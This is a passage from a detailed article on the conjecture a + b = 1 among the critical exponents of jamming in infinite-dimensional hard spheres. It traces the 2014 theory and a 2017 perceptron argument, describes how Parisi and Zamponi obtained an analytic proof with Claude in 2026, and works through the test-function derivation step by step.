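1. Making the entropy stationary gives 1/γ(y) = y s(y) − ∫₁^y s(z) dz, where s(y) = (φ̂/2) ∫ e^h P̂ (ĵ′ − hH/γ)² dh. Differentiating with respect to y gives y ds/dy = −(dγ/dy)/γ².
2. One can also differentiate s(y) directly, using the equations for P̂ and ĵ. This gives y ds/dy = −(dγ/dy)/γ² × (φ̂/2) ∫ e^h P̂ F² dh.
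3. Comparing the two results gives (φ̂/2) ∫ e^h P̂ F² dh = 1, so the replicon is zero. The identity holds at every y, not only at the tightest level.
4. Since the integral stays equal to 1 at every y, its derivative is zero. Using the equations for P̂ and ĵ once more turns this into 2 ∫ e^h P̂ F²(1 − F) dh = (γ/y) ∫ e^h P̂ (F′)² dh.
5. When y is large, F is nearly 1 to the left of the matching region and nearly 0 to its right. Both integrals therefore receive contributions only from inside the region, where P̂ is y^a p₁ and F is f. With b = (1 + c)/2, all powers of y cancel.

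What remains is the marginal-stability condition

N/D = 1/2, with N = ∫ p₁ f²(1 − f) dt and D = ∫ p₁ (f′)² dt

The linear equation determines p₁ only up to a constant factor, which cancels in the ratio. For a given c, everything in N and D is known, so the condition selects a value of c.

Comparing the results in step 3 requires dividing by dγ/dy, which must not be zero. In a hierarchy with finitely many levels, γ is constant except at isolated jumps, so the argument fails. The argument therefore establishes marginal stability only for the continuous hierarchy, and a solution with finitely many levels does not have to be marginally stable.

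The identity in step 3 also gives the number of contacts. At very large y, F is the step function, and the identity becomes (φ̂/2) ∫ p₀ dz = 1, where the integral is over negative z. The theory's average number of contacts per sphere is dφ̂ times the same integral, which equals 2d. This is Maxwell's isostatic value, and it follows from the vanishing replicon at any jamming density.

Charbonneau and colleagues computed only this eigenvalue in their 2014 paper. If the solution is stable, a single zero eigenvalue is enough to make it marginal, but stability also requires the other eigenvalues to have the right sign. They left those for later work and relied partly on the analogy with spin glasses, for which earlier authors had calculated all the eigenvalues.

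### The values

The exponents now follow from a search in one variable. Choose c, solve for J, find a and p₁, and compute N/D. Then change c until the ratio is 1/2. The result is

a = 0.29213, b = 0.70787, c = 0.41574

Charbonneau and colleagues put the error below one unit in the last digit, an estimate they call conservative.

They also checked that the original equations lead to this solution without any assumption about scaling. They solved the equations numerically with 100 levels at φ̂ = 10, up to y = 10,000. As y grew, the rescaled curves for ĵ and P̂ approached the calculated J and p₁, and Δ(y) approached the predicted power law.

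The theory agrees less fully with simulated packings, where it predicts exponents much more reliably than absolute sizes. The cages shrank with a power close to the predicted κ, but the constant in front of the power law did not match. The theory predicts that this constant falls as the inverse square of the dimension, but it barely changed in the simulations. Charbonneau and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the simulated dimensions being far from infinite.

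According to the review *Low temperature amorphous solids* (2022), the exponents also determine how avalanche sizes are distributed in disturbed packings and how the shear modulus, a measure of stiffness, grows in hard-sphere glasses near jamming.

### Checking the sum and Wyart's relations

The sum is easy to check:

a + b = 0.29213 + 0.70787 = 1.00000

The physical exponents follow from the rounded values of a, b and c:

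α = 0.29213/0.70787 = 0.41269

θ = (0.41574 − 0.29213)/(0.70787 − 0.41574) = 0.12361/0.29213 = 0.42313

κ = 1 + 0.41574 = 1.41574

The result for θ differs slightly from the published 0.42311 because of rounding. Near the solution, θ changes almost six times as fast as c, so an error in the sixth decimal of c affects the fifth decimal of θ.

With the published θ, Wyart's relations give

1/(2 + θ) = 1/2.42311 = 0.41269, which equals α

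2 − 2/(3 + θ) = 2 − 2/3.42311 = 1.41574, which equals κ

The agreement follows from the sum. If b = (1 + c)/2, then c = 2b − 1, and if a + b = 1, then a = 1 − b. All three physical exponents then depend on b alone:

α = a/b = (1 − b)/b

θ = (c − a)/(b − c) = (3b − 2)/(1 − b)

κ = 1 + c = 2b

Adding 2 to θ gives

2 + θ = (2 − 2b + 3b − 2)/(1 − b) = b/(1 − b) = 1/α

which is α = 1/(2 + θ). Adding another 1 gives 3 + θ = 1/(1 − b), so

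2 − 2/(3 + θ) = 2 − 2(1 − b) = 2b = κ

Conversely, substituting the general formulas for α and θ into α = 1/(2 + θ), and using only b = (1 + c)/2, gives a(1 − a) = b(1 − b), so either a = b or a + b = 1. The theory requires a < c < b, which rules out a = b. The relation for κ also leads to a + b = 1. In the infinite-dimensional theory, proving a + b = 1 is therefore equivalent to proving either of Wyart's relations.

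### Why the sum was unexpected

The relation b = (1 + c)/2 comes from the way the walkers spread, but a + b = 1 has no visible cause. The number a comes from the behaviour of p₁ at the two ends of the line, c comes from a ratio of integrals over the middle, and the sum a + b appears in neither condition.

For most values of c, the sum is not 1. Charbonneau and colleagues studied a simplified version of the linear equation, with J set to zero, and found a = 0.29110 at c = 0.4 and a = 0.38923 at c = 0.5. The corresponding values of b are 0.70 and 0.75, so a + b is 0.991 and 1.139. They remark that the condition fixing a is too complicated to make a a simple rational function of c. Restoring J lowers a only slightly.

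As c increases from 0.4 to 0.5, a rises and 1 − b falls, and they cross in between. In the full equations, they cross at c = 0.41574, exactly where N/D equals 1/2. The definition of N/D gives no apparent reason for it to equal 1/2 there. Parisi and Zamponi describe the sum a + b = 1 as compatible with both conditions but "not manifest in either".

The five matching digits seemed unlikely to be an accident, because the sum reproduced both of Wyart's relations. Parisi and Zamponi also mention an unpublished check on an unphysical solution, in which p₁ changes sign once. That solution also satisfied a + b = 1 when N/D was 1/2. An accidental match at one value of c would be unlikely to recur for a different solution.

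The 2014 paper calls a + b = 1 "a relation that we were not able to prove", although it held to arbitrary numerical precision. The paper concludes that marginality in phase space and marginality in the contact network must be closely related, and calls for the connection to be made explicit.

The same puzzle arose in the perceptron. Franz and colleagues derived its exponents in 2017 from equations with different variables, in which κ replaces c. The identity then becomes a = 1 − κ/2, and solving the equations again confirmed it only numerically. They wrote that a proof directly from the equations must be possible in principle, but they did not have one.

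## 2015–2025: a derivation from the other side of the transition

Franz and colleagues derived a = 1 − κ/2 analytically in the same perceptron paper in which they confirmed it numerically. Parisi and Zamponi were two of the paper's five authors, and it appeared on 2 June 2017, nine years to the day before the preprint of the new proof. Physics World accurately reports that the researchers tried and failed to obtain a formal mathematical proof of the sum, but it omits this earlier derivation.

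Since b = κ/2, the relation a = 1 − κ/2 is equivalent to a + b = 1. The five physicists said their argument gives "an independent proof" of the relation. The argument does not use the detailed shapes of J and p₁, and it approaches jamming from the side that the 2014 theory leaves out.

### The jammed side

Hard spheres reach jamming from below. In the perceptron, this is the side where the particle can satisfy every constraint. Franz and colleagues also solved the model on the other side, where the obstacles leave no free region. There the particle must violate some constraints, and it settles where the total penalty for these violations is lowest.

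Let h be the gap between the particle and an obstacle. A violated constraint has a negative h and adds h²/2 to the energy, so it pushes back with a force −h. Soft spheres squeezed beyond jamming behave the same way. The pressure p is the average of −h over all constraints, with satisfied ones counting as zero, and it vanishes at jamming.

To compare two copies of the system, physicists use a number q, which is 1 if the copies are in the same position and falls as they move apart. The difference 1 − q is proportional to the squared distance between them. Now warm the system to a small temperature T. Each copy vibrates around its resting place, and two copies in the same valley have

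q = 1 − χT

The response χ measures how far a little heat spreads the copies, so it is larger in softer valleys. On the satisfiable side, copies can differ even at zero temperature because they have room to move. For the two sides to join, χ must grow without limit as the system approaches jamming from the jammed side.

Marginal stability also fixes the number of contacts, or violated constraints, per variable at (1 + 1/χ)², where χ is the response. At χ = 100 the system has about 2 per cent more contacts than an isostatic one, and the excess disappears at jamming.

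### Two regimes in one hierarchy

In the 2014 theory, the distance between copies falls as y^(−κ) at the finer levels of the hierarchy. Equivalently, y grows as (1 − q)^(−1/κ), with an exponent of about −0.706. In the jammed phase, y instead grows as (1 − q)^(−1/2) at the finest levels, as it does in the standard spin-glass model at zero temperature.

When χ is large, a single solution contains both laws. At coarse levels, the system is indistinguishable from one exactly at jamming. At fine levels, the softness of the violated constraints becomes noticeable, and the solution follows the ordinary law of the jammed phase. The change happens around a value q*, which moves towards 1 as χ grows.

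To locate q*, Franz and colleagues examined a coefficient in the equations for the gaps. If y is A/√(1 − q) at the finest levels, this coefficient is

[A/√(1 − q)] / [1 + 2A√(1 − q)]

When A√(1 − q) is much less than 1, the denominator is close to 1 and the ordinary law holds. When it is much greater than 1, the coefficient becomes proportional to 1/(1 − q), as it is at jamming. The crossover therefore occurs where A√(1 − q*) is about 1.

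The size of A follows from the differentiated marginal-stability condition, which for spheres becomes N/D = 1/2. In the jammed phase the same condition makes A proportional to χ P(0), where P(0) is the density of constraints with zero gap at the finest levels. The crossover condition is then

χ P(0) √(1 − q*) ~ 1

where ~ means equal up to a constant factor.

### Two power laws for χ

The first law comes from matching the two regimes. In the jamming regime, the density at zero gap grows as y^a, which is (1 − q)^(−a/κ). Beyond q* it changes little, so P(0) keeps roughly the value it had there:

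P(0) ~ (1 − q*)^(−a/κ)

Substituting this into the crossover condition gives

χ ~ (1 − q*)^(a/κ − 1/2)

The second law comes from the pressure. As in the sphere theory, the density P counts gaps between reference positions, and its negative side has a width of y^(−c), or (1 − q*)^((κ−1)/κ) at the crossover. The actual violations are smaller because the particle gives way. A contact of stiffness 1 pushes against a spring of stiffness 1/χ that ties the particle to its reference position, and the balance reduces a violation from h to h/(1 + χ). For large χ, the pressure is therefore

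p ~ (1 − q*)^((κ−1)/κ) / χ

A separate calculation shows that p is proportional to 1/χ². Near jamming, this requires

χ ~ (1 − q*)^((1−κ)/κ)

Both laws describe the same χ at the same crossover, so their powers must be equal:

a/κ − 1/2 = (1 − κ)/κ

Multiplying by κ gives a − κ/2 = 1 − κ, and hence

a = 1 − κ/2

The algebra is shorter in the notation of the 2014 theory. If y* is the crossover level, the matching gives χ ~ y*^(b−a) and the pressure gives χ ~ y*^c. Therefore b − a = c, and since c = 2b − 1, a + b = 1.

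With the published exponents, 1 − q* is raised to the power −0.29366 in both laws, so each tenfold increase in χ makes 1 − q* about 2,500 times smaller. If κ stayed the same but a were 0.35, the two laws would put the crossover at different values of 1 − q*. Ignoring constant factors, these values would differ by a factor of about 45 at χ = 1,000. The disagreement would keep growing towards jamming, so no choice of constants could remove it.

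### Why the pressure goes as 1/χ²

The relation between p and χ has its own derivation from a balance of forces. In the regime where the perceptron jams like a packing, a particle at the centre of its sphere would satisfy every constraint, so the violated constraints push the particle inwards from the surface. Franz and colleagues replaced the fixed surface with an outward force, whose strength μ they chose to keep the particle at the right radius.

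They then used the fact that the integral of a total derivative vanishes. At zero temperature, this gives μ as the sum of a term proportional to the pressure p and a term proportional to the average of h² over the violated constraints. Close to jamming, the violations are small and their squares are much smaller, so μ is proportional to p.

The replica equations give a second expression for μ. If the entropy is stationary with respect to the radius and marginal stability fixes the number of contacts, then μ = 1/χ². Comparing this with the first expression gives p ∝ 1/χ².

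This also yields two predictions. The number of contacts above the isostatic value is about 2/χ per variable, so it should grow as the square root of the pressure. The violations all shrink in proportion to 1/χ², so the energy should grow as the square of the pressure. Simulated packings of soft spheres agree with both.

### Its standing as a proof

This is a good argument, and it uses marginal stability, the condition that selects c, as any correct derivation must. The sum a + b differs from 1 at most values of c, so an argument that worked without this condition would also prove the identity where it is false. The argument here uses the condition twice, in the number of contacts and in the position of the crossover.

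The pressure half of the derivation is better established. It rests on an exact balance and the replica equations, and simulations of soft spheres support it. The simulations do not test the other half, because neither of the two predictions contains the exponent *a*.

The matching half assumes that the jamming regime extends as far as q* and the ordinary regime begins there, with nothing else in between. Franz and colleagues wrote that the jamming solution "must emerge" from the ordinary one as χ grows. They checked that the powers of 1 − q in the coefficient agree, but did not construct a solution that passes from one regime to the other.

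The join is approximate. Continuing the formula for the coefficient beyond the crossover gives 1/2 divided by 1 − q, while the jamming solution has (κ − 1)/κ, or about 0.294, in place of the 1/2, so the formula evidently has the right power of 1 − q but the wrong constant. The claim that the density hardly changes beyond q* has a similar problem. Franz and colleagues calculated a correction proportional to √(1 − q), which is small at the finest levels. But for negative gaps its coefficient grows with A, and at the crossover A√(1 − q*) is about 1, so the correction there is as large as the density itself.

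Neither problem changes a power of χ if the crossover is as simple as the argument supposes. Constants drop out when the two exponents are compared, so a density wrong by a factor of two would still give a = 1 − κ/2. A mathematician would still want control over the solution around q* and want to exclude a third regime there. The close numerical agreement makes such a regime very unlikely but does not rule it out.

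The derivation concerns the perceptron, but its result also holds for spheres because the two problems share the same equations close to jamming. The argument needs the perceptron's jammed phase only for what it reveals about those equations.

Franz and colleagues could not prove that the pressure vanishes in proportion to the distance from the jamming line, and relied on numerical solutions for that. The derivation of a = 1 − κ/2 does not need this result, because it expresses everything in terms of χ instead of the distance from jamming.

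### What was still missing

Even with this argument, Franz and colleagues wanted a "more direct analytical proof". Such a proof would use only the non-linear equation, the linear equation and the marginal-stability condition, without relying on the jammed phase, the response χ or the crossover. Finding it was still an open problem in 2026.

The matching argument does not seem to have changed how the relation was taught, at least at first. Urbani (2018), in *Statistical Physics of glassy systems*, a draft of lectures given in late 2017, introduced a = 1 − κ/2 as holding "within the numerical precision". Urbani, a co-author of the perceptron paper, then used Wyart's stability argument, not the matching, to explain the resulting link between α and θ. The matching may have been left out for teaching reasons, since the lectures worked out the scaling equations only on the satisfiable side and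 the matching would have required a second solution. Still, a student reading the notes would have learned that the theory supported the relation numerically and that the explanation came from a mechanical argument outside the theory.

Parisi and Zamponi gave a similar impression in their 2026 preprint. They wrote in the abstract that a + b = 1 "could not be proven", and none of the preprint's 24 references is to the 2017 paper. The statement is fair if it refers to a proof from the scaling equations for J and p₁, but it is incomplete as a history of the relation. A reader who knows only the preprint would conclude that Claude found the theory's first analytical reason for the sum.

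The omission also makes the physics seem newer than it was. Parisi and Zamponi present their proof as showing that phase-space and mechanical marginal stability are equivalent within the infinite-dimensional theory, at the level of the critical exponents. The 2017 argument had already derived Wyart's relation between α and θ from the replica equations, with the usual rigour of theoretical physics. Only a direct derivation from the equations that define the exponents was missing.

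## 2026: how the conversation with Claude went from numerical code to a proof

Parisi suggested asking an AI model for the missing derivation after he and Zamponi had made no progress on it in years. The agreement with Wyart's results had made them think the explanation would need "entirely new physical concepts", as Zamponi put it in Live Science's *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI* (July 2026). They also saw the old problem as an ideal test for the new models, according to Avico's *Due fisici e un'intelligenza artificiale hanno risolto un problema matematico decennale* (2026).

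### Why the problem suited a model

According to Physics World, Claude was a good match for the problem because the physicists could state it precisely. They had a clear conjecture, already knew the answer numerically and lacked only an analytic proof. The whole problem fits on a page, and working on it requires no knowledge of spheres.

The numerical answer also made it unlikely that the effort would be wasted. A model asked to prove a false conjecture may produce a convincing but wrong proof, but five matching digits and Wyart's relations already supported a + b = 1. Parisi and Zamponi could also judge any answer themselves, because they had helped to derive the equations and checking a proof would take careful reading but no new experiment.

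Zamponi says in Avico's article that they chose Claude because its mathematical reasoning "seemed" slightly more advanced. He does not describe giving the problem to any rival model, so the choice is not evidence that another model would have failed.

Parisi and Zamponi used Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic's larger line of models, for the derivation. They say it carried this out with "minimal supervision from us". They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a smaller and cheaper line, only to refine some minor steps.

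### Numerical code first

The conversation began with a request for a C++ program to solve the non-linear equation for J numerically by the shooting method. Charbonneau and colleagues had used the same method in 2014, so Claude's first task was to reproduce a result that the physicists already had.

The problem gives only the limits of J at the two ends, so the program has to guess J(0) and J′(0). It then computes the curve outwards in small steps and checks how the curve misses those limits.

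If the guessed slope at t = 0 is too shallow, J turns upwards to the right of zero and grows roughly as t^(1/b), or t^1.41. If the slope is too steep, J falls below zero and keeps falling. The program can find the slope in between, for which J decays to zero as it should, by repeatedly halving the range of possible slopes. The same search to the left of zero, where J must settle at 1, generally gives a different slope. Since J can have only one slope at t = 0, the program then varies J(0) until the two agree.

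Two features of this equation can cause problems for a program. The first is the step H, which makes J″ jump by 2/c, or about 4.8, at t = 0. A numerical step that straddles zero would smear out the jump and lose accuracy, so it is best to start at t = 0 and work outwards in both directions. The second is that the equation has a series of solutions with the correct limits, which Parisi and Zamponi classify by how often f changes sign. The physical solution is the one in which f stays between 0 and 1, but a program that starts from a poor guess could converge to one of the others.

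The search for a is similar. The program computes p₁ from left to right for a trial value of a. If the value is too large, p₁ eventually rises steeply, and if it is too small, p₁ crosses zero and falls steeply.

### Raising the precision

Reproducing the published five decimals was only a first step, because Parisi and Zamponi wanted to check the conjecture to high precision. If a + b were 1.0000001, five decimals would not show the difference from 1, but eight would.

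Halving an interval is a slow but reliable way to gain digits. Starting from an interval of length 1, it takes 17 halvings to fix a number to five decimals and 34 to fix it to ten. The search for a must be repeated for each trial value of c, so finding both to ten decimals this way means following p₁ along the line more than a thousand times, which a compiled program can do quickly.

The value of c also has to be at least as precise as the test. Judging by the simplified equation that Charbonneau and colleagues studied, an error of one unit in the tenth decimal place of c would shift a + b by about 1.5 units in that place.

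Rounding is a harder limit, because ordinary C++ numbers hold only about 16 significant digits. For t > 0, the unwanted part of p₁ grows roughly as exp(b t²/c), where b/c is about 1.70, so an error in the sixteenth digit at t = 0 becomes as large as p₁ at around t = 4.7. Doubling the number of digits moves that point only to about t = 6.6. But computing N and D requires p₁ only where f is changing from 1 to 0, and f is already negligible by t = 4.7.

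During the conversation, Parisi mistyped an equation, and Claude reported that it had no solution. A single wrong sign can cause this. For example, if the term −H in the equation for J were +H, the equation would reduce to J + 1 = 0 on the far left, where J levels off and its derivatives vanish. J would then have to approach −1 there, but it is required to approach 1.

A program given such an equation would never converge, and a user could easily blame the code or the starting guess. Recognising that the equation was wrong avoided a search for faults in either. It also mattered for the later proof, which depends on terms that would not cancel exactly if the equation had a wrong sign or coefficient.

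### The request for a proof

Parisi and Zamponi asked for an analytic proof only at the end, after Claude had reproduced the old results. In Physics World, Zamponi calls this "the natural next step" and gives the question as "If a + b = 1, can you prove why?" He explains in a statement quoted in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* (Lee, 2026) that they hoped an answer would give them a new understanding of the equations.

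The numerical work had probably made this request easier to answer. Checking the sum numerically requires both differential equations, the definition of f and the marginal-stability condition, so the conversation must already have contained them in a precise form. The central argument of the published proof uses exactly these ingredients. The last part of the proof also uses the 2014 theory's equation for ĵ, before the two variables y and h merge into t.

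Claude's first answer came quickly, and Zamponi describes its basic idea as essentially correct. In outline, the idea is to multiply the linear equation for p₁ by a test function, a freely chosen function of t, and integrate over the whole line. A suitable test function built from f gives an identity that links a + b to the integrals N and D. Marginal stability makes the terms with N and D cancel, leaving (a + b − 1)K = 0, where K is another integral. This implies a + b = 1 as long as K is not zero, so the published proof ends by showing that K is positive.

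Parisi sent the output to Zamponi as a file in LaTeX, the typesetting language most physicists use for their papers. Zamponi read it on an aeroplane. He told Live Science that he could see as he read that the core idea was correct, and that the moment changed his view of what such models can do in theoretical physics.

The first version also contained errors. Lee describes the physicists as building on Claude's suggestions to reach a more solid proof. In their preprint, Parisi and Zamponi claim a smaller role in the mathematics, writing that they pointed out some inconsistencies in an early version and that the model then corrected them by itself. Finding such inconsistencies can take as much understanding as correcting them.

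### Claude's account of how it found the test function

When asked how it had found the test function, Claude said that it had worked backwards from the desired result. This was a sensible approach because the physicists had supplied both the target, a + b = 1, and the condition N/D = 1/2. One can suppose that an identity connects the two, write down the integrals it would have to contain, and then look for a test function that produces them.

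However, a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached an answer. The model generates the explanation afterwards, as it generates any other reply, and the explanation can be plausible without matching the computation that produced the proof. Working backwards is also the textbook way to choose a test function, so Claude could have given the same explanation even if it had tried several functions in turn or reproduced a pattern from similar proofs in its training data.

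Bucci (2026), in *L'AI dimostra un teorema. Ma è il matematico a spiegare perché funziona*, favours an explanation closer to the last of these. He argues that a language model learns patterns from a vast number of mathematical arguments, including typical choices of test function, and can then propose a step that nobody has tried in a new problem that resembles familiar ones. This explanation fits the case well, because multiplying an equation by a test function and integrating is a standard technique. But it is a general account of language models, and Bucci does not test it on this conversation.

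The two explanations are compatible, since a model could have learned from its training data to work backwards. An experiment could partly separate them by giving the same model the equations many times, sometimes with the target a + b = 1 and sometimes without it. If the model found the same test function equally often without the target, working backwards from the result could not be the main explanation. The conversation cannot settle this, because Claude knew the target when it produced the proof.

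### What the 40 prompts covered

The 40 prompts cover both the numerical work and the proof. Parisi and Zamponi do not say how many went to each, but they asked for the proof only at the end, so it must have taken fewer than 40 prompts, perhaps far fewer.

The 40 prompts include the work of reproducing the 2014 result, which readers of the press coverage could easily miss. Live Science reports that the researchers prompted Claude 40 times "in order to get a publishable solution", and later that they had a verified analytic solution after a total of just 40 prompts. The article mentions that Claude first reproduced the 2014 result, but does not explain that the total includes this step. Bucci, writing less than a week after the preprint appeared, correctly places the request for a proof after the physicists had guided the model through the numerical study and the C++ code.

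The figure of 40 prompts may also leave out the refinements with Sonnet 4.6. Parisi and Zamponi count the prompts in one "conversation" but write that they deposited the full text of the "conversations", so there may have been more than one.

The number of prompts is a poor measure of effort. A single prompt can be a request for a whole program or for one corrected sign, and the count does not include the hours that the physicists spent checking the answers. The newspaper *Il Fatto Quotidiano* claimed in a headline, which appears on the news aggregator Zazoom's page *Giorgio Parisi risolve un rompicapo fisico decennale con l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), that Claude would never have succeeded without days of instruction and guidance. This need not contradict Zamponi's remark that the idea came quickly, because the whole exchange could have taken days even if Claude produced the central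 idea soon after the request for a proof.

### From Claude's draft to the published text

Once Parisi and Zamponi were satisfied with the argument, they asked the model to write it down as a proof, which it did in mathematical language. They checked the draft, edited it for accuracy and readability, and removed some passages they considered obscure and unnecessary for the proof.

The published text therefore draws on Claude's output without reproducing it verbatim. Its formal structure of numbered lemmas, remarks and theorems is more typical of mathematics than of Parisi and Zamponi's field. That structure probably owes something to Claude's draft, but the preprint does not mark who wrote which sentences.

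Parisi and Zamponi deposited the full text of the conversations in Zenodo, a public archive for research materials. Zamponi told Physics World that when an AI model sparks a genuinely new idea, its "thought processes" should be on public record. The transcripts record the physicists' questions and Claude's replies in order, so readers can check how much of the argument was in Claude's answers before the editing began. They cannot fully show Claude's thought processes, for the same reason that Claude's explanation of its method is weak evidence.

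The *Journal of Statistical Mechanics: Theory and Experiment*, which had published the conjecture in 2014, published the proof on 1 July 2026, 29 days after the preprint.

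## The key step: one test function that yields the identity

Claude's argument multiplies the equation for p₁ by a test function and uses only basic calculus, so a reader who can integrate by parts can check every line. Parisi and Zamponi call the choice of test function the crucial idea of the proof.

### The method on a toy equation

Consider the equation

p″ + (tp)′ = −λp

where p(t) falls to zero at both ends faster than any power of t, and λ is an unknown number. Like the equation for p₁, it has acceptable solutions only for certain values of that number. To find one of them, multiply both sides by t and integrate over the whole line. Integration by parts moves the derivatives from p onto t, and the boundary terms vanish because p decays so fast:

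∫ t p″ dt = −∫ p′ dt = 0

∫ t (tp)′ dt = −∫ t p dt

The left side of the equation therefore gives −∫tp dt and the right side gives −λ∫tp dt, so

(λ − 1) ∫ t p dt = 0

If a product is zero, at least one factor is zero. Hence λ = 1, unless the integral vanishes.

The function p = t exp(−t²/2) confirms this. Differentiating gives p″ = (t³ − 3t) exp(−t²/2) and (tp)′ = (2t − t³) exp(−t²/2). Their sum is −t exp(−t²/2) = −p, so λ is 1. The integral of tp is √(2π), or about 2.51.

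If p is even, meaning that p(−t) = p(t), the contributions to ∫tp dt from positive and negative t cancel. The identity then reduces to 0 = 0 and gives no information about λ. The first four solutions of the toy equation show how often this happens:

| λ | p(t) | ∫ t p dt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | exp(−t²/2) | 0 |
| 1 | t exp(−t²/2) | 2.51 |
| 2 | (t² − 1) exp(−t²/2) | 0 |
| 3 | (t³ − 3t) exp(−t²/2) | 0 |

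The identity holds in every row, but it determines λ only in the second. In the last row p is odd, and the integral still vanishes because p is negative for small positive t and positive further out. Concluding that λ = 1 therefore requires knowing more about p. It is enough that p is odd and positive for all t > 0, since tp is then never negative.

The test function t works so neatly because integration by parts turns it into a multiple of itself. Most functions do not behave like this. With t³ in its place, the result is

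(λ − 3) ∫ t³ p dt + 6 ∫ t p dt = 0

which leaves λ undetermined until a second relation between the two integrals is available. The proof of a + b = 1 resembles this case. Its test function also produces several integrals, and marginal stability supplies the missing relation between them.

### The equation that f inherits from J

The test function is built from f = H + (c/2)J″, which already appears in the marginal-stability condition. It is also present, slightly hidden, in the linear equation

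(c/2) p₁″ = (a − cH) p₁ + (b − cH) t p₁′ − (c²/2)(p₁′J′ + p₁J″)

Here the terms −cH p₁ and −(c²/2) p₁J″ add up to −c f p₁. Before using f in a test function, one needs to know its second derivative, and the non-linear equation for J provides it. Moving H to the left side of that equation gives

f = (−b + cH) t J′ + J + (c²/4)(J′)²

On either side of t = 0, H is constant and can be treated as a number. Differentiating once gives

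f′ = (−b + cH)(J′ + tJ″) + J′ + (c²/2) J′J″

and differentiating again gives

f″ = (−b + cH)(2J″ + tJ‴) + J″ + (c²/2)[(J″)² + J′J‴]

The next step is to remove the higher derivatives of J. By the definition of f, (c/2)J″ is f − H, and (c/2)J‴ is f′. Multiplying the last equation by c/2 and substituting gives

(c/2) f″ = (1 − 2b + 2cH)(f − H) + c(f − H)² + (c²/2) J′f′ − (b − cH) t f′

Since b = (1 + c)/2, the number 1 − 2b is −c. The first two terms on the right then have c(f − H) as a common factor:

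c(f − H)(−1 + 2H + f − H) = c(f − H)(f − 1 + H)

To the right of zero, where H = 0, this is c f(f − 1). To the left, where H = 1, it is c(f − 1)f, which is the same. The step has dropped out of these terms, and what remains is

(c/2) f″ = −c f(1 − f) + (c²/2) J′f′ − (b − cH) t f′

The derivation treated the two half-lines separately, so f must also join smoothly at t = 0. If its slope jumped there, integrating by parts would leave an extra term. The function is continuous at t = 0. The formula for f′ there contains an additional cJ′ on the left, where H = 1. On the right, J″ is larger by 2/c, which makes the term (c²/2)J′J″ larger by cJ′, so the two slopes agree. The second derivatives also agree, because H appears in the equation for f only in a term multiplied by t, which vanishes at t = 0.

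### Integrating the equation for p₁

Now take any smooth function ξ(t) that goes to zero very fast at both ends. Multiply the linear equation by ξ, integrate over the whole line, and move all derivatives away from p₁. Three terms contain derivatives:

∫ ξ p₁″ dt = ∫ p₁ ξ″ dt

∫ ξ (b − cH) t p₁′ dt = −∫ p₁ (b − cH)(ξ + tξ′) dt

∫ ξ (p₁′J′ + p₁J″) dt = ∫ ξ (p₁J′)′ dt = −∫ p₁ J′ξ′ dt

The step causes no trouble in the second line, because the quantity that would jump at t = 0 is multiplied by t. Collecting everything on one side gives

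∫ p₁ [(c/2) ξ″ − (a − cH) ξ + (b − cH)(ξ + tξ′) − (c²/2) J′ξ′] dt = 0

The two terms with cHξ cancel, which leaves

∫ p₁ [(c/2) ξ″ + (b − a) ξ + (b − cH) tξ′ − (c²/2) J′ξ′] dt = 0

This holds for every permitted ξ. It is the counterpart of multiplying the toy equation by an unspecified function.

The function ξ must vanish quickly because p₁ grows on the far left and falls too slowly on the far right. With ξ = 1, the boundary terms do not vanish and ∫p₁ dt is infinite. Discarding the boundary terms anyway would remove every term with a derivative and leave (b − a)∫p₁ dt = 0. If p₁ is positive, this would mean a = b, which is false.

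### Choosing ξ = f(1 − f)

The proof uses the test function

ξ = f(1 − f)

Since f goes from 1 on the far left to 0 on the far right, ξ vanishes at both ends. Apart from powers of t, 1 − f falls as exp(−0.70 t²) on the left, and f falls as exp(−1.70 t²) on the right. On the left, p₁ grows only roughly as |t|^0.42, which is negligible compared with this decay, so all the integrals are finite.

The derivatives of the test function are

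ξ′ = (1 − 2f) f′

ξ″ = (1 − 2f) f″ − 2(f′)²

Inserting the equation for f into the second line gives

(c/2) ξ″ = (1 − 2f)[−c f(1 − f) + (c²/2) J′f′ − (b − cH) t f′] − c(f′)²

The other terms of the integral identity are

(b − a) f(1 − f) + (b − cH) t (1 − 2f) f′ − (c²/2) J′ (1 − 2f) f′

Both expressions contain J′f′ multiplied by (c²/2)(1 − 2f), with a plus sign in the first and a minus sign in the second, so these terms cancel. The terms in tf′, multiplied by (b − cH)(1 − 2f), also have opposite signs and cancel. With them go the last traces of J′, of the step and of the explicit factor t. What is left inside the integral is

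(b − a) f(1 − f) − c(1 − 2f) f(1 − f) − c(f′)²

or, after multiplying out the middle term,

(b − a − c) f(1 − f) + 2c f²(1 − f) − c(f′)²

Only three integrals remain:

K = ∫ p₁ f(1 − f) dt

N = ∫ p₁ f²(1 − f) dt

D = ∫ p₁ (f′)² dt

In terms of these, the identity is (b − a − c)K + 2cN − cD = 0. Because c = 2b − 1, the first bracket equals 1 − a − b, and therefore

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b) K

The marginal-stability condition of the 2014 theory, N/D = 1/2, means that D = 2N. The left side is then zero, and

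(1 − a − b) K = 0

If K is not zero, a + b = 1.

This derivation does not refer to the jammed phase or to what happens when a contact opens. Live Science reports that the physicists were surprised to find the solution in the equations, without any outside physical assumption.

### A check at small c

The identity c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K does not depend on marginal stability, so it should also hold at values of c where a + b is not 1. Very small c is a good test because everything can be worked out by hand.

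Let t = √c s, and let c go to zero. Then b approaches 1/2. Since a must lie between 0 and c, it approaches zero, and p₁ becomes constant over the region where f changes. Set this constant to 1. In the equation for f, the terms with f(1 − f) and J′f′ become negligible, which leaves

d²f/ds² = −s df/ds

The solution f(s) that falls from 1 to 0 has slope −exp(−s²/2)/√(2π), so f(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds s.

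The integrals are then known exactly. The integral of the squared slope over s is 1/(2√π), and the integral of f(1 − f) over s is 1/√π. Converting back to t gives

D = 1/(2√(πc)) and K = √(c/π)

The integral N is smaller than K, so cN is negligible compared with cD. The left side of the identity is therefore cD = √(c/π)/2. On the right side, 1 − a − b = 1/2, so (1 − a − b)K is also √(c/π)/2.

In this limit N/D goes to zero instead of the 1/2 that marginal stability requires, and a + b is 1/2 instead of 1. The example can be used to check the coefficients of D and K, but not the coefficient of N, because the N term vanishes.

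### Why this test function works

Parisi and Zamponi call the two cancellations "non-trivial but explicit". They have a common cause, which becomes visible when the terms with derivatives of ξ are grouped together as

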